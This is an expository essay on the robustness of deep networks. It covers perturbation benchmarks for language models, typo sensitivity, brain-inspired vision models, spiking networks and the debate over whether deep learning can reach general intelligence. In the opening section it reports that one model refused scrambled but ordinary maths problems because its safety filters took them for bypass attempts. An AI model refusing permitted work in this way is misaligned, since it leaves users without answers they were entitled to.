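*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made much larger changes to the text of competition mathematics problems without changing the mathematics. Its 13 changes included reversing the word order, mixing two problems together letter by letter and writing the text in a zigzag. In nearly every case, the model also received the rule for undoing the change.

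GPT-5.4 lost only 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. Several models that anyone can download did far worse, and two of them lost 47 and 53 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals rather than bad reasoning. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, but it needs a different fix from bad reasoning.

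Gemini's average obscures a large difference between layouts. It solved 99 per cent of the problems from one year's competition when the text ran left to right on one line and right to left on the next, but 65 per cent when the same text ran down one column and up the next. These are not slight changes, since a person would need pen and paper and some effort to unscramble either version. The test also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which raises the same question about output limits as the disk puzzles.

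In another experiment, they left the problems unchanged but gave each model several unrelated ones in a single request and scored only the last. Every downloadable model did worse on that problem after working through the others, while the commercial models were less affected.

Computer programs allow a cleaner kind of change, because a tester can alter a program's input and calculate the correct output exactly. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would produce. GPT-5.2 was right 99.12 per cent of the time on the original inputs, but its accuracy fell by 19.52 points on altered ones, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly. Contamination would produce a large fall from a nearly perfect score, but some of the new inputs may also have been harder for GPT-5.2. Gemini's result shows that a language model can handle such changes,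 so the fall is not inevitable for the whole approach.

### Typing errors

Typing errors most closely test the critics' claim that the slightest change may cause failure. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on four sets of questions about reading, common sense and arithmetic. They took a tenth of the words and changed one letter in each, either replacing it with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard or swapping it with the letter after it.

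With the wrong keys, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent. GPT-4o lost 8 points under the same conditions, so there was no clear improvement in two years. Swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy less, by 5 points without the extra reasoning and 9 with it.

The cause seems to be how models split text into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, but a misspelled one breaks into several unusual fragments. In the models that Zhu and colleagues could inspect, these fragments drew attention away from the rest of the question. Adding "um" or "you know" also makes a question longer but leaves the other words intact, and it hardly affected those models.

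Spell-checking did not consistently restore the lost accuracy, and neither did asking a model to reason step by step or to repair the text first. When the researchers replaced the damaged fragments inside one small model with similar undamaged ones, its accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 42 to 52 per cent, still far below the 80 per cent it reached on clean text.

Part of the loss may have occurred because typing errors made some problems impossible to answer. Most failures on the arithmetic problems involved damaged numbers, and if an error turns 50 rolls into 60, nobody can work out the intended answer. But the four smaller models also lost between 14 and 17 points to wrong keys on multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, where a reader could usually guess the intended word.

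## Whether likeness to the brain brings robustness

The case against deep networks rests on an unstated assumption that making them more like the brain would make them less brittle. Some supporters of brain imitation state this openly. Xie (2024), in *Orangutan*, writes that many scholars blame deep networks' poor generalization and limited adaptability on how much their inner workings differ from the brain's. To test the assumption, researchers need to compare a network that has an added biological feature with a control network that has the feature's side effects, such as extra noise, without the biology.

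### A simulated visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys, the first area of cortex to process images. They then attacked each network by making changes to images that were too small to see. Networks that predicted the neurons better also resisted the attacks better (correlation 0.85). The pattern did not generally extend to ordinary corruptions such as blur.

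The correlation doesn't show which property causes the other. The three best predictors of V1 responses had all undergone adversarial training, which uses no brain data, so their likeness to V1 could be a by-product of robustness.

The team therefore built V1 into a network. They replaced the first layers of ResNet-50 with a fixed block of three steps and trained only the layers after it. In the first step, filters respond to stripes of a certain width and angle at each place in the picture, with widths and angles drawn from measurements in monkeys. The second step imitates two types of V1 cell, one of which responds wherever exactly the stripes fall. The third adds noise to each unit's activation z:

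noisy output = z + √z × n

Here n is a random number from a standard bell curve, so the variance of the noise equals the activation, roughly as in real neurons. The team scaled the activations to average 0.324 spikes, the average for monkey neurons over 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise is typically √0.324, or about 0.57, nearly twice the signal.

With this block, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 16.4 to 51.1 per cent, almost matching adversarial training (52.3), which takes far more computation. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose only from 38.8 to 40.0 per cent, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 75.6 to 71.7. Nearly all of the 18-point gain that the team reports, averaged over attacks and corruptions, came from the attacks.

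### Biology or noise

When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise, accuracy on attacked pictures dropped by 30.6 points, while accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures rose slightly. Without noise, the V1 filters and cell types accounted for only about 3 of the 18 points. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the gain. The noise and the filters therefore helped much more together than separately.

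Noise can make a network look robust by randomly changing the error slopes an attacker calculates. To reduce this problem, the team averaged ten calculations at each step of an attack. They also attacked a network that had trained with noise after switching the noise off, and more than half of the gain in robustness remained. Training with noise had apparently made the later layers give the same answer despite small changes in their input.

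Noise is found throughout the nervous system, so it is still a biological feature in a loose sense, but it isn't specific to vision. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that noise also protects networks that process sound. The networks with and without noise predicted real V1 neurons about equally well but differed greatly in their resistance to attack, so likeness to V1, as measured by those predictions, doesn't explain the protection.

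In the reviews that NeurIPS published in 2020, one of the paper's referees suspected that noise explained the resistance to attacks and that large filters, which average over more of the picture, explained the resistance to corruptions. The referee doubted that either property was unique to V1. Another referee wanted stronger attacks, because many earlier defences had failed when tested properly.

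Su and Kempe (2023) ran such a test in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, using CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. They let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, a common standard and eight times the largest such change in the original comparison. The network with the simulated V1 classified 9.5 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly, about the same as guessing. An adversarially trained network classified 31.5 per cent correctly.

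Su and Kempe then replaced the monkey-based block with wavelets, a standard set of mathematical filters, followed by noise of the same size for every unit. At one noise level, this network got 20.7 per cent of attacked pictures right and 56.3 per cent of clean ones, close to the V1 network's 58.7. Without noise, it got almost none of the attacked pictures right. So the noise mattered again, but copying the details of V1 measured in monkeys was unnecessary. The general form of V1's filters may still matter, because wavelets also respond to stripes at various scales and angles.

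Some evidence suggests that matching the details of V1 helps with corruptions. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) removed the noise and compared two networks with V1-like filters. One took its filter properties from monkey data, while the other's were drawn evenly and independently from the same range. The network based on monkey data got about 8 per cent more corrupted pictures right than an ordinary network. The other network lost that gain and did worse than the one based on monkey data on all 15 kinds of corruption.

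Noise cannot explain this result. However, the evenly chosen set included combinations of stripe width and filter size that are rare in monkeys, and these strongly influenced later layers. A third network, with artificial filters that also excluded those combinations, would show whether matching monkeys matters or only leaving out a few unhelpful filters.

### Adding the retina

In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) put a model of the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex in front of the simulated V1. They also tried PRIME, an ordinary engineering method that trains a network on pictures distorted in many ways. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network got right. "Restyled" pictures include cartoons, drawings and sketches.

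| Network | Attacked | Corrupted | Restyled | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 8.3 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 75.4 |
| With V1 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 72.9 |
| With retina, relay and V1 | 28.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 31.3 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 62.4 |
| Ordinary, PRIME | 14.3 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 76.0 |
| With retina, relay and V1, PRIME | 30.7 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 72.0 |

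The extra biology helped a little with each kind of change but reduced clean accuracy. Averaged over the three kinds, it did no better than PRIME on an ordinary network (36.1 against 36.5 per cent), and PRIME did not reduce clean accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average, 42.7 per cent, mainly because the biological layers helped with attacks and PRIME helped with the other kinds of change. Under the largest attacks tested, the accuracy of both biological networks without PRIME fell to zero.

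Piper and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Removing one class of retinal cell, or the step that adjusts for local contrast, made the model noticeably less like real V1 but had almost no effect on robustness. Removing the whole V1 block lowered the average only from 44.6 to 44.3 per cent on a reduced set of attacks. If likeness itself brought robustness, these changes should have reduced robustness more.

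### Training on recordings from animals

Instead of building in a model of the cortex, researchers can push a network towards the activity of a real one. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed natural pictures to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. A model fitted to the recordings removed much of their noise. From its predictions, the team calculated how similarly the mouse cortex responds to each pair of pictures, i and j. They then trained networks to classify pictures with an extra penalty for disagreeing with the mice. In simplified form, the quantity to minimize is

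classification error + λ × Σ (network similarityᵢⱼ − mouse similarityᵢⱼ)²

The constant λ sets how much the mice count. The resulting networks coped better with noise and with adversarial attacks.

Any penalty might have helped by restraining the network, so the team also used shuffled neural data, which keep the same numbers but no longer match the pictures. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), which found a similar gain with recordings from monkeys, notes that the shuffled data did not give Li and colleagues' networks similar benefits. This is better evidence for the premise than the V1 block, because it rules out a general effect of adding a penalty and shows that the gain depended on something in how mice respond to particular pictures.

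The robustness gained from neural data may have a simple source. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaces the similarities taken from mouse neural data with ones computed directly from the pixels. Networks trained this way behaved much like those trained on neural data. Both kinds relied more than usual on low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark in a picture rather than its fine texture. Since many attacks and some kinds of noise mostly alter fine texture, a network that relies less on it has an advantage against them.

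Blurring also removes fine texture, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) finds that it makes networks behave more like people. But ignoring fine detail is not enough to make a network robust. According to *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022), adversarially trained networks rely heavily on low frequencies and do very badly in fog, which hides broad patterns. Networks with biological features use a mixture of low and middle frequencies and handle fog better.

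Recordings from people are harder to use because most come from outside the skull. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used electrical recordings from the scalp and found small but consistent gains.

### Liquid networks in new surroundings

Image tests say little about systems that have to act. Liquid networks, a brain-inspired design that takes some of its ideas from the worm *C. elegans*, have had a more practical test. Each unit has a state x that follows

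dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

Here τ and A are constants learned in training, and f is a positive quantity that depends on the current input and on other units. The unit's effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). If τ is 1 second, the effective time constant is about 1 second when f is close to zero and 0.2 seconds when f is 4. The network can therefore react at different speeds to different inputs while its weights stay fixed.

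In 2023 Makram Chahine and colleagues at MIT trained several kinds of network to fly a drone towards a target, using demonstrations by human pilots. They then flew the drone in different seasons and surroundings without further training. Liquid networks kept finding the target despite large changes of scenery, while other recurrent networks often failed. The team attributes this to the liquid networks having learned to attend to the target and ignore the background.

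The liquid networks did succeed under distribution shift on a physical machine, and added noise doesn't explain their success. But they differ from the other models tested in several mathematical respects at once, so the comparison doesn't show that their resemblance to a worm's nervous system was responsible. They were also trained with ordinary backpropagation. The goal stayed the same in every setting, so the experiment tested robustness to changes in scenery, but not the ability to take on new tasks.

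### Why spiking networks can look robust

Spiking networks resemble brains more than liquid networks do, and some have scored well against adversarial attacks, but those scores need careful interpretation. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 when its voltage V reaches the threshold θ. The slope of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies slopes along each path through the network, so a single zero makes the product zero. The fast gradient sign method then changes each pixel by ε × 0, which leaves the image unchanged, so the network appears robust. Yet if V is 0.98 and θ is 1, a change to the image that raises V by 0.03 still makes the neuron fire.

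This problem is called gradient masking. It also affects training, so engineers replace the step's slope with a smooth stand-in called a surrogate gradient. An attacker can do the same, but a poor stand-in points the attack in the wrong direction, so the attack may fail even if the network isn't robust. A fair test uses several stand-ins, along with attacks that use the network's outputs instead of slopes. It should also confirm that accuracy falls to zero when the attacker can make very large changes to the input, a check that Dapello and colleagues' noisy network passed.

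Large spiking models have begun to approach ordinary ones on standard tasks but have not overtaken them. SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, is a language model that converts its activations into spikes. Its 7-billion-parameter version started from the weights of an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B, and after further training recovered most, but not all, of that model's scores on standard tests. Much of its ability therefore came from a network that does not spike. Its developers emphasize speed on very long inputs and lower energy use, which are useful advantages but separate from robustness.

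### How robust human vision is

The premise also depends on brains resisting the changes that fool networks. One of Dapello and colleagues' referees asked whether they do, citing an experiment that Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues published in 2018. They altered pictures to fool a group of networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same pattern of changes turned upside down. The upside-down pattern was a good control because it degraded the picture just as much without favouring the wrong answer.

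Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that much smaller changes can influence people who don't have to hurry. They showed people two altered versions of a picture, say of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither did, but people picked more often than chance the version that would push a network towards "cat", even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

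In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues designed small changes to pictures that would disturb the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. Individual neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. If the neurons in a robust visual system are this sensitive, copying them more exactly may not make a network much more robust.

These results don't show that people see the way networks do. Elsayed and colleagues' effect depended on very brief viewing, and someone who can look again usually identifies the animal correctly. People in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment had to choose, and a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from believing that a vase is a cat. Guo and colleagues measured single neurons, but an animal's decision draws on many. The brain might average out individual neurons' errors, or correct them through feedback and eye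 movements that most vision networks lack.

The comparison also favours people because nobody can calculate the gradients of a living person's brain, so attackers have to design images that fool networks and then try them on people. Unhurried human vision is clearly more stable than a network facing an attacker with full access, but no experiment has given people an equally difficult test.

### Proposals for closer imitation

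Supporters of closer imitation usually argue that researchers have copied too little of the brain. In *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems behave differently from the brain because their mechanisms differ. They propose eight lines of research, including models of specific brain structures and robots that combine the brain's methods with AI's. But they also observe that simpler, more abstract networks came to perform so well because they are easier to stack into very large systems. They give reasons to look for better mechanisms but do not test whether any of them would reduce brittleness.

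In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) argues from the fact that brains run on about 20 watts and learn continuously, sometimes from a single experience, which is difficult for today's large networks. He proposes representing information as small sets of active neurons and learning by switching connections on and off instead of adjusting weights. His core algorithm fits into 50 lines of code. He calls a minimal form of AGI a realistic research goal, but his worked examples are much more modest and include classifying handwritten digits.

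Xie's Orangutan system models the brain in more detail, including neurons with several compartments, cortical columns and short-lived changes in synapses. The long-term goal is near-human intelligence, but Xie tested the system on handwritten digits, viewed through simulated eye movements. LeCun's much simpler network could already read digits in 1989, so success on this task cannot show that the extra detail brings general ability.

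Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests keeping the networks as they are and changing their training data. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, describes text and speech as a partial record of brain activity. If A(t) is what a person does over time and B(t) is the activity of the person's brain, then B(t) contains the causes of A(t) and much else. Brain scans provide an approximation, B*(t), which Donoso hopes includes useful information missing from text, such as how someone weighed two options before choosing a word.

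Because scans are expensive, he would save them for two stages of training. In the first, brain signals would supplement the human ratings that developers use to teach models what people prefer. In the second, scans of people thinking through problems would help guide a model's step-by-step reasoning. He expects such data to help with weaknesses such as perception that fails under small changes.

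Donoso calls his paper theoretical, and it reports no model trained this way. The work he builds on used brain signals for narrower tasks, such as recognizing images and controlling robots. A convincing trial would need at least two controls. One model should receive the same scans matched to the wrong people or sentences, like the shuffled data in the mouse experiment. Another should receive extra ratings and written reasoning that cost as much to collect as the scans.

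## From brittleness to a verdict on general intelligence

Suppose all four premises were true, so that deep networks copied only something static from the brain, succeeded only in closed environments and failed after small changes. It still would not follow that this route can't reach AGI, because the premises describe existing systems, while the conclusion also covers systems that nobody has built yet.

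The evidence a critic needs depends on the conclusion. A critic can show that present systems are not AGI by finding ordinary intellectual tasks that people can do and these systems can't. The long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are good candidates. To show that deep learning needs an addition, a critic has to show that the failures persist as developers supply more data, computing power and training, and that they shrink when somebody adds the missing part. To show that no method of this kind can succeed, a critic needs a proof covering every possible network, or a law of nature that rules them all out. More examples of failure wouldn't be enough, because the next design might avoid them.

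Yue and Shyu write that deep learning will struggle to become AGI however it develops, but their examples of specialized networks support only a claim about present systems. Most of the better-known critics argue for adding something to deep learning, but they disagree about what to add.

### Whether symbols have to be built in

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, set a target below AGI, a "robust" intelligence that could reliably apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult does. He thought deep learning had produced "pointillistic" intelligence instead, which works in many cases and fails in others that look much the same. When he told the language model GPT-2 that two of six frogs had left a log and three had joined, it gave the number now on the log as seventeen.

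His simplest example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers. It trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0, and it copies new even numbers correctly. But given 0011, it typically outputs 0010. This happens because backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to its input. The last digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it never change, and the output neuron for that digit learns to give 0 every time. A person who sees the same examples concludes that the output always equals the input.

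A network that used the same weights for every digit would copy the final 1 correctly, so the example exposes a flaw in one design, not in all deep networks. But someone has to decide to treat all digits alike, and that decision builds part of the rule into the network. Marcus wants engineers to build in much more. In his hybrid systems, neural networks would recognize patterns, while a symbolic part would store explicit knowledge, track what is where, and reason about it.

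In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus pointed out that AlphaGo was already a hybrid of a neural network and a hand-written search program. He also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time so players can't memorize the layout. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries 3 to 1.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports a more recent experiment, in which researchers at Tufts University tested robot-control systems on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best ordinary network. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, while the ordinary networks never finished.

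The failures shrank when the researchers added the planner, which supports the claim that deep learning needs an addition. But the Tower of Hanoi is an ideal task for a planner because a programmer can write down its exact rules. The result doesn't show that hybrids would do better in open settings, where nobody can write down the rules and where Marcus considers deep learning weakest.

Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, agree with Marcus that making networks bigger isn't enough to build human-like intelligence. They also agree that such intelligence has to manipulate symbols, but they think a network can learn to do this from experience, as children learn to carry digits in long multiplication. They argue that critics keep mistaking solvable problems for permanent limits. Single-layer networks couldn't compute some functions, deeper ones were at first too hard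 to train, and later they needed too many labelled examples, but researchers found a way past each problem.

When people asked the image generator DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus takes such errors as evidence that the system has no grasp of how the parts of a sentence fit together. Browning and LeCun treat symbolic ability as a matter of degree, so in their view a system that gets some of these pictures right has some of it. They expect progress from learning on several kinds of data at once, more working memory, and better world models, which are learned models that predict what would happen next so that the system can compare possible actions.

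They also worry that a symbolic module would create a bottleneck. Its steps are all-or-nothing, so backpropagation has no slopes to follow through it. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called hybrid methods "incompatible" with neural-network learning. That claim is too strong if it means nobody can train a network alongside a symbolic program. AlphaZero's network learned to match the results of its search without needing slopes to pass through the search.

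Both sides could claim GPT-6 Astra as evidence. ARC Prize found that the model represented the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product builds them. But if Astra learned to do this through ordinary training, Browning and LeCun can claim the result too. Evidence that OpenAI built in special machinery for symbols would strengthen Marcus's case. He complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, so its success can't yet settle the dispute.

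### Fixed interfaces and slow learning

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, is more pessimistic and calls current neural networks a poor basis for AGI. He expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, and to have common sense and long-term memory. One of his objections is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, so changing them means retraining from scratch. He also describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat strong players at the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. Even weak human players can cope with a new map.

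AlphaStar's failure is a clear case of brittleness, but the general claim about retraining is too broad. Wang and colleagues kept the core of their mouse network and fitted only the outer parts to each new animal. A fixed interface also doesn't have to limit a system to a few tasks. People do very different jobs with the same screen, keyboard and mouse, and a program can use them too.

Sublime also argues that deep learning needs a differentiable measure of success, which many tasks lack. But networks can learn from rewards that aren't differentiable, such as a win or a loss.

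His most mathematical argument uses a quantity L for how far a trained system can go beyond its examples. L is negative if the system can't handle the examples, zero if it handles only those, and positive if it generalizes. He states that for a fixed network and problem, L approaches zero as the number of examples grows, and infers that repeated rounds of training must eventually stop improving the system.

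He doesn't derive this limit from anything more basic. Even if it is correct, it may be harmless, because a perfect learner's L would also fall to zero once its examples covered every problem and left nothing to generalize to. The limit also doesn't determine where improvement stops. If successive rounds add 40, 20 and 10 points to a score, and the gains keep halving, the total approaches 80. Whether that is a success depends on whether people score, say, 70 or 90.

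Chollet objects more to how much practice networks need than to what they can do. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so even great skill is weak evidence of intelligence if it took enormous experience. Sublime reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, played about 196 million games against itself. At two hours a game, that would take nearly 45,000 years of continuous play.

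Chollet's remedy is for models to adapt during use, through test-time training or by searching for new programs. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 counts in its favour by his measure, although the score doesn't account for any practice the model had before the test.

### Whether anyone could model a brain well enough

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend the strongest conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues that AGI is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which in outline runs as follows:

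1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can do this for a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

By a complex system, they mean one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and which nobody can describe by averages without losing information. They add that even an approximate model will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Suppose that a model's error starts at size ε and doubles in every period of length T. After time t, it is

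error = ε × 2^(t/T)

If the initial error is a millionth of the quantity being predicted, it grows as large as the quantity itself after about 20 doublings. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate delays this by only about ten more doublings. If brains behave like this, nobody will be able to predict exactly what a particular brain will do very far ahead.

But an AGI doesn't have to predict any particular brain. A weather simulation soon departs from the actual weather and still produces realistic storms. In the same way, a simulated person who started as an exact copy of somebody and then made different choices could be just as intelligent as the original. Rapaport also argues that there is no generic brain to copy and that human intelligence covers a wide range. An AGI only has to get within that range.

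Rapaport's main reply is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Mathematicians know that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith use this result as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof about complex systems. In Rapaport's view, they show at most that nobody can model the brain perfectly with current mathematics.

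Landgrebe and Smith consider the possibility of new mathematics, but answer that it would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunters could not have imagined calculus either. He also points out that a textbook on complex systems Landgrebe and Smith cite rejects the idea that such systems are beyond understanding.

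Rapaport also denies that an AGI would need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, but human drivers don't have it. People act on partial knowledge of the world all the time, and a machine might too.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about prediction, their argument would count mainly against exact brain simulation. It would apply to deep networks only if AGI required emulating the brain, a stronger form of the unstated premise that AGI must resemble the brain. Rapaport rejects this premise but doesn't defend deep learning on its own. He thinks it lacks real abilities to remember, reason and plan, and he would combine it with symbolic methods.

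### The case for continuing

Supporters of deep learning can point out that networks have already become less brittle, most clearly vision networks trained on broader data. This progress makes it hard to accept the claim in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) that networks' failure to extrapolate beyond their data was "absolute" and that their limitations were not diminishing.

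Tsimenidis argued that the real world offers endless possibilities and that more data only widens the range a network has memorized. This would settle the question if networks could learn only individual answers, but even the small attention layer described earlier learned a procedure that it could apply to new multipliers. Improvement has still been uneven, as the results on typing errors and ring attacks showed.

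In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. According to Scientific American, he told Nature that the lesson still applies and that adding a hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake". In 2020, Marcus answered that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition. That was a good reply at the time, but it is weaker now that language models can hold open-ended conversations.

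Some people think developers have reached AGI or nearly have. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "basically 70 to 80%" of the way to believing it was here, as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports. He expected an AI within a couple of years that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, but with abilities that were still "jagged", or much stronger in some areas than in others. On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no specific definition or further evidence.

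Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the claim at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response to a 2026 essay in Nature which argued that AGI already exists. They argue that the essay changes the meaning of the term, which originally required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and not just high scores on chosen tests. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of changing the definition too, by making it stricter. It notes that Marcus has made a bet listing ten requirements for AGI, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

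None of these claims depends on how closely the systems resemble a brain, since the definition of AGI concerns only what a system can do.

### Whether a system can be general and brittle

Brockman's "jagged" AGI would be a contradiction if general intelligence required equal reliability everywhere. Definitions differ on this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose 2007 definition Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. In simplified form, their measure is a weighted sum:

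intelligence = Σ (weight of an environment × success in that environment)

A system could score highly on this measure and still fail completely in a few environments. Brockman also describes a floor, a minimum level of performance on almost every task. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but can't read a misspelled question might score well on the weighted sum but fall below the floor.

People don't meet a strict minimum standard on every task either. Few surgeons could draft a contract, and people misidentify altered pictures that they see for only a fraction of a second. So it would be unfair to say a machine isn't general just because it has some blind spots. But people can often make up for these failures, as when a surgeon studies law or someone who misreads a picture looks again.

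This suggests that a better test than counting failures is whether a system can notice a weakness and overcome it with a reasonable amount of experience. KataGo fails this test on ring attacks, which amateur players easily learn to stop. Persistent brittleness like this is much better evidence against general intelligence than an occasional silly mistake.

### Predictions and what happened

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because he thought it obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. In March 2022, after that deadline, Marcus wrote in Nautilus that not one radiologist had been replaced, and that the consensus was that people and machines complemented each other. Deep learning could outperform radiologists at reading scans without replacing them, but hospitals that had stopped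 training radiologists would have regretted it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more accurate prediction in a 2021 blog post. He wrote that within a few years, computers that could think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Language models now do both, though not always reliably, and people still disagree about whether they think.

The critics' record is also mixed. Marcus predicted in 2020 that systems which did not reason with detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Scott Alexander later pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that new versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that these systems had merely seen more text and still lacked models of the world. This reply makes his prediction hard to test. If a successful system lacks such models, he can call its success shallow, and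 if it turns out to have them, as Astra apparently does, the prediction no longer applies to it.

His 2022 suggestion that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns was easier to test, and it looks wrong for deep learning as a whole. GPT-4 came out a year later, and systems built on deep networks have kept improving. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) made the narrower claim that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. That claim has held up better, since much of the later progress came from training models to reason and giving them tools and memory, not just from making them larger.

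Other critics treated a weakness of the systems of their time as a permanent limit. Tsimenidis wrote in 2020 that self-driving cars had come no closer to full autonomy in cities. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though only within mapped areas. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport had remarked that ChatGPT arguably did respond that way, though he denied that it understood what it wrote.

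Two newer forecasts are still unresolved. Brockman expects jagged AGI by about 2028. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a program can check the answers.
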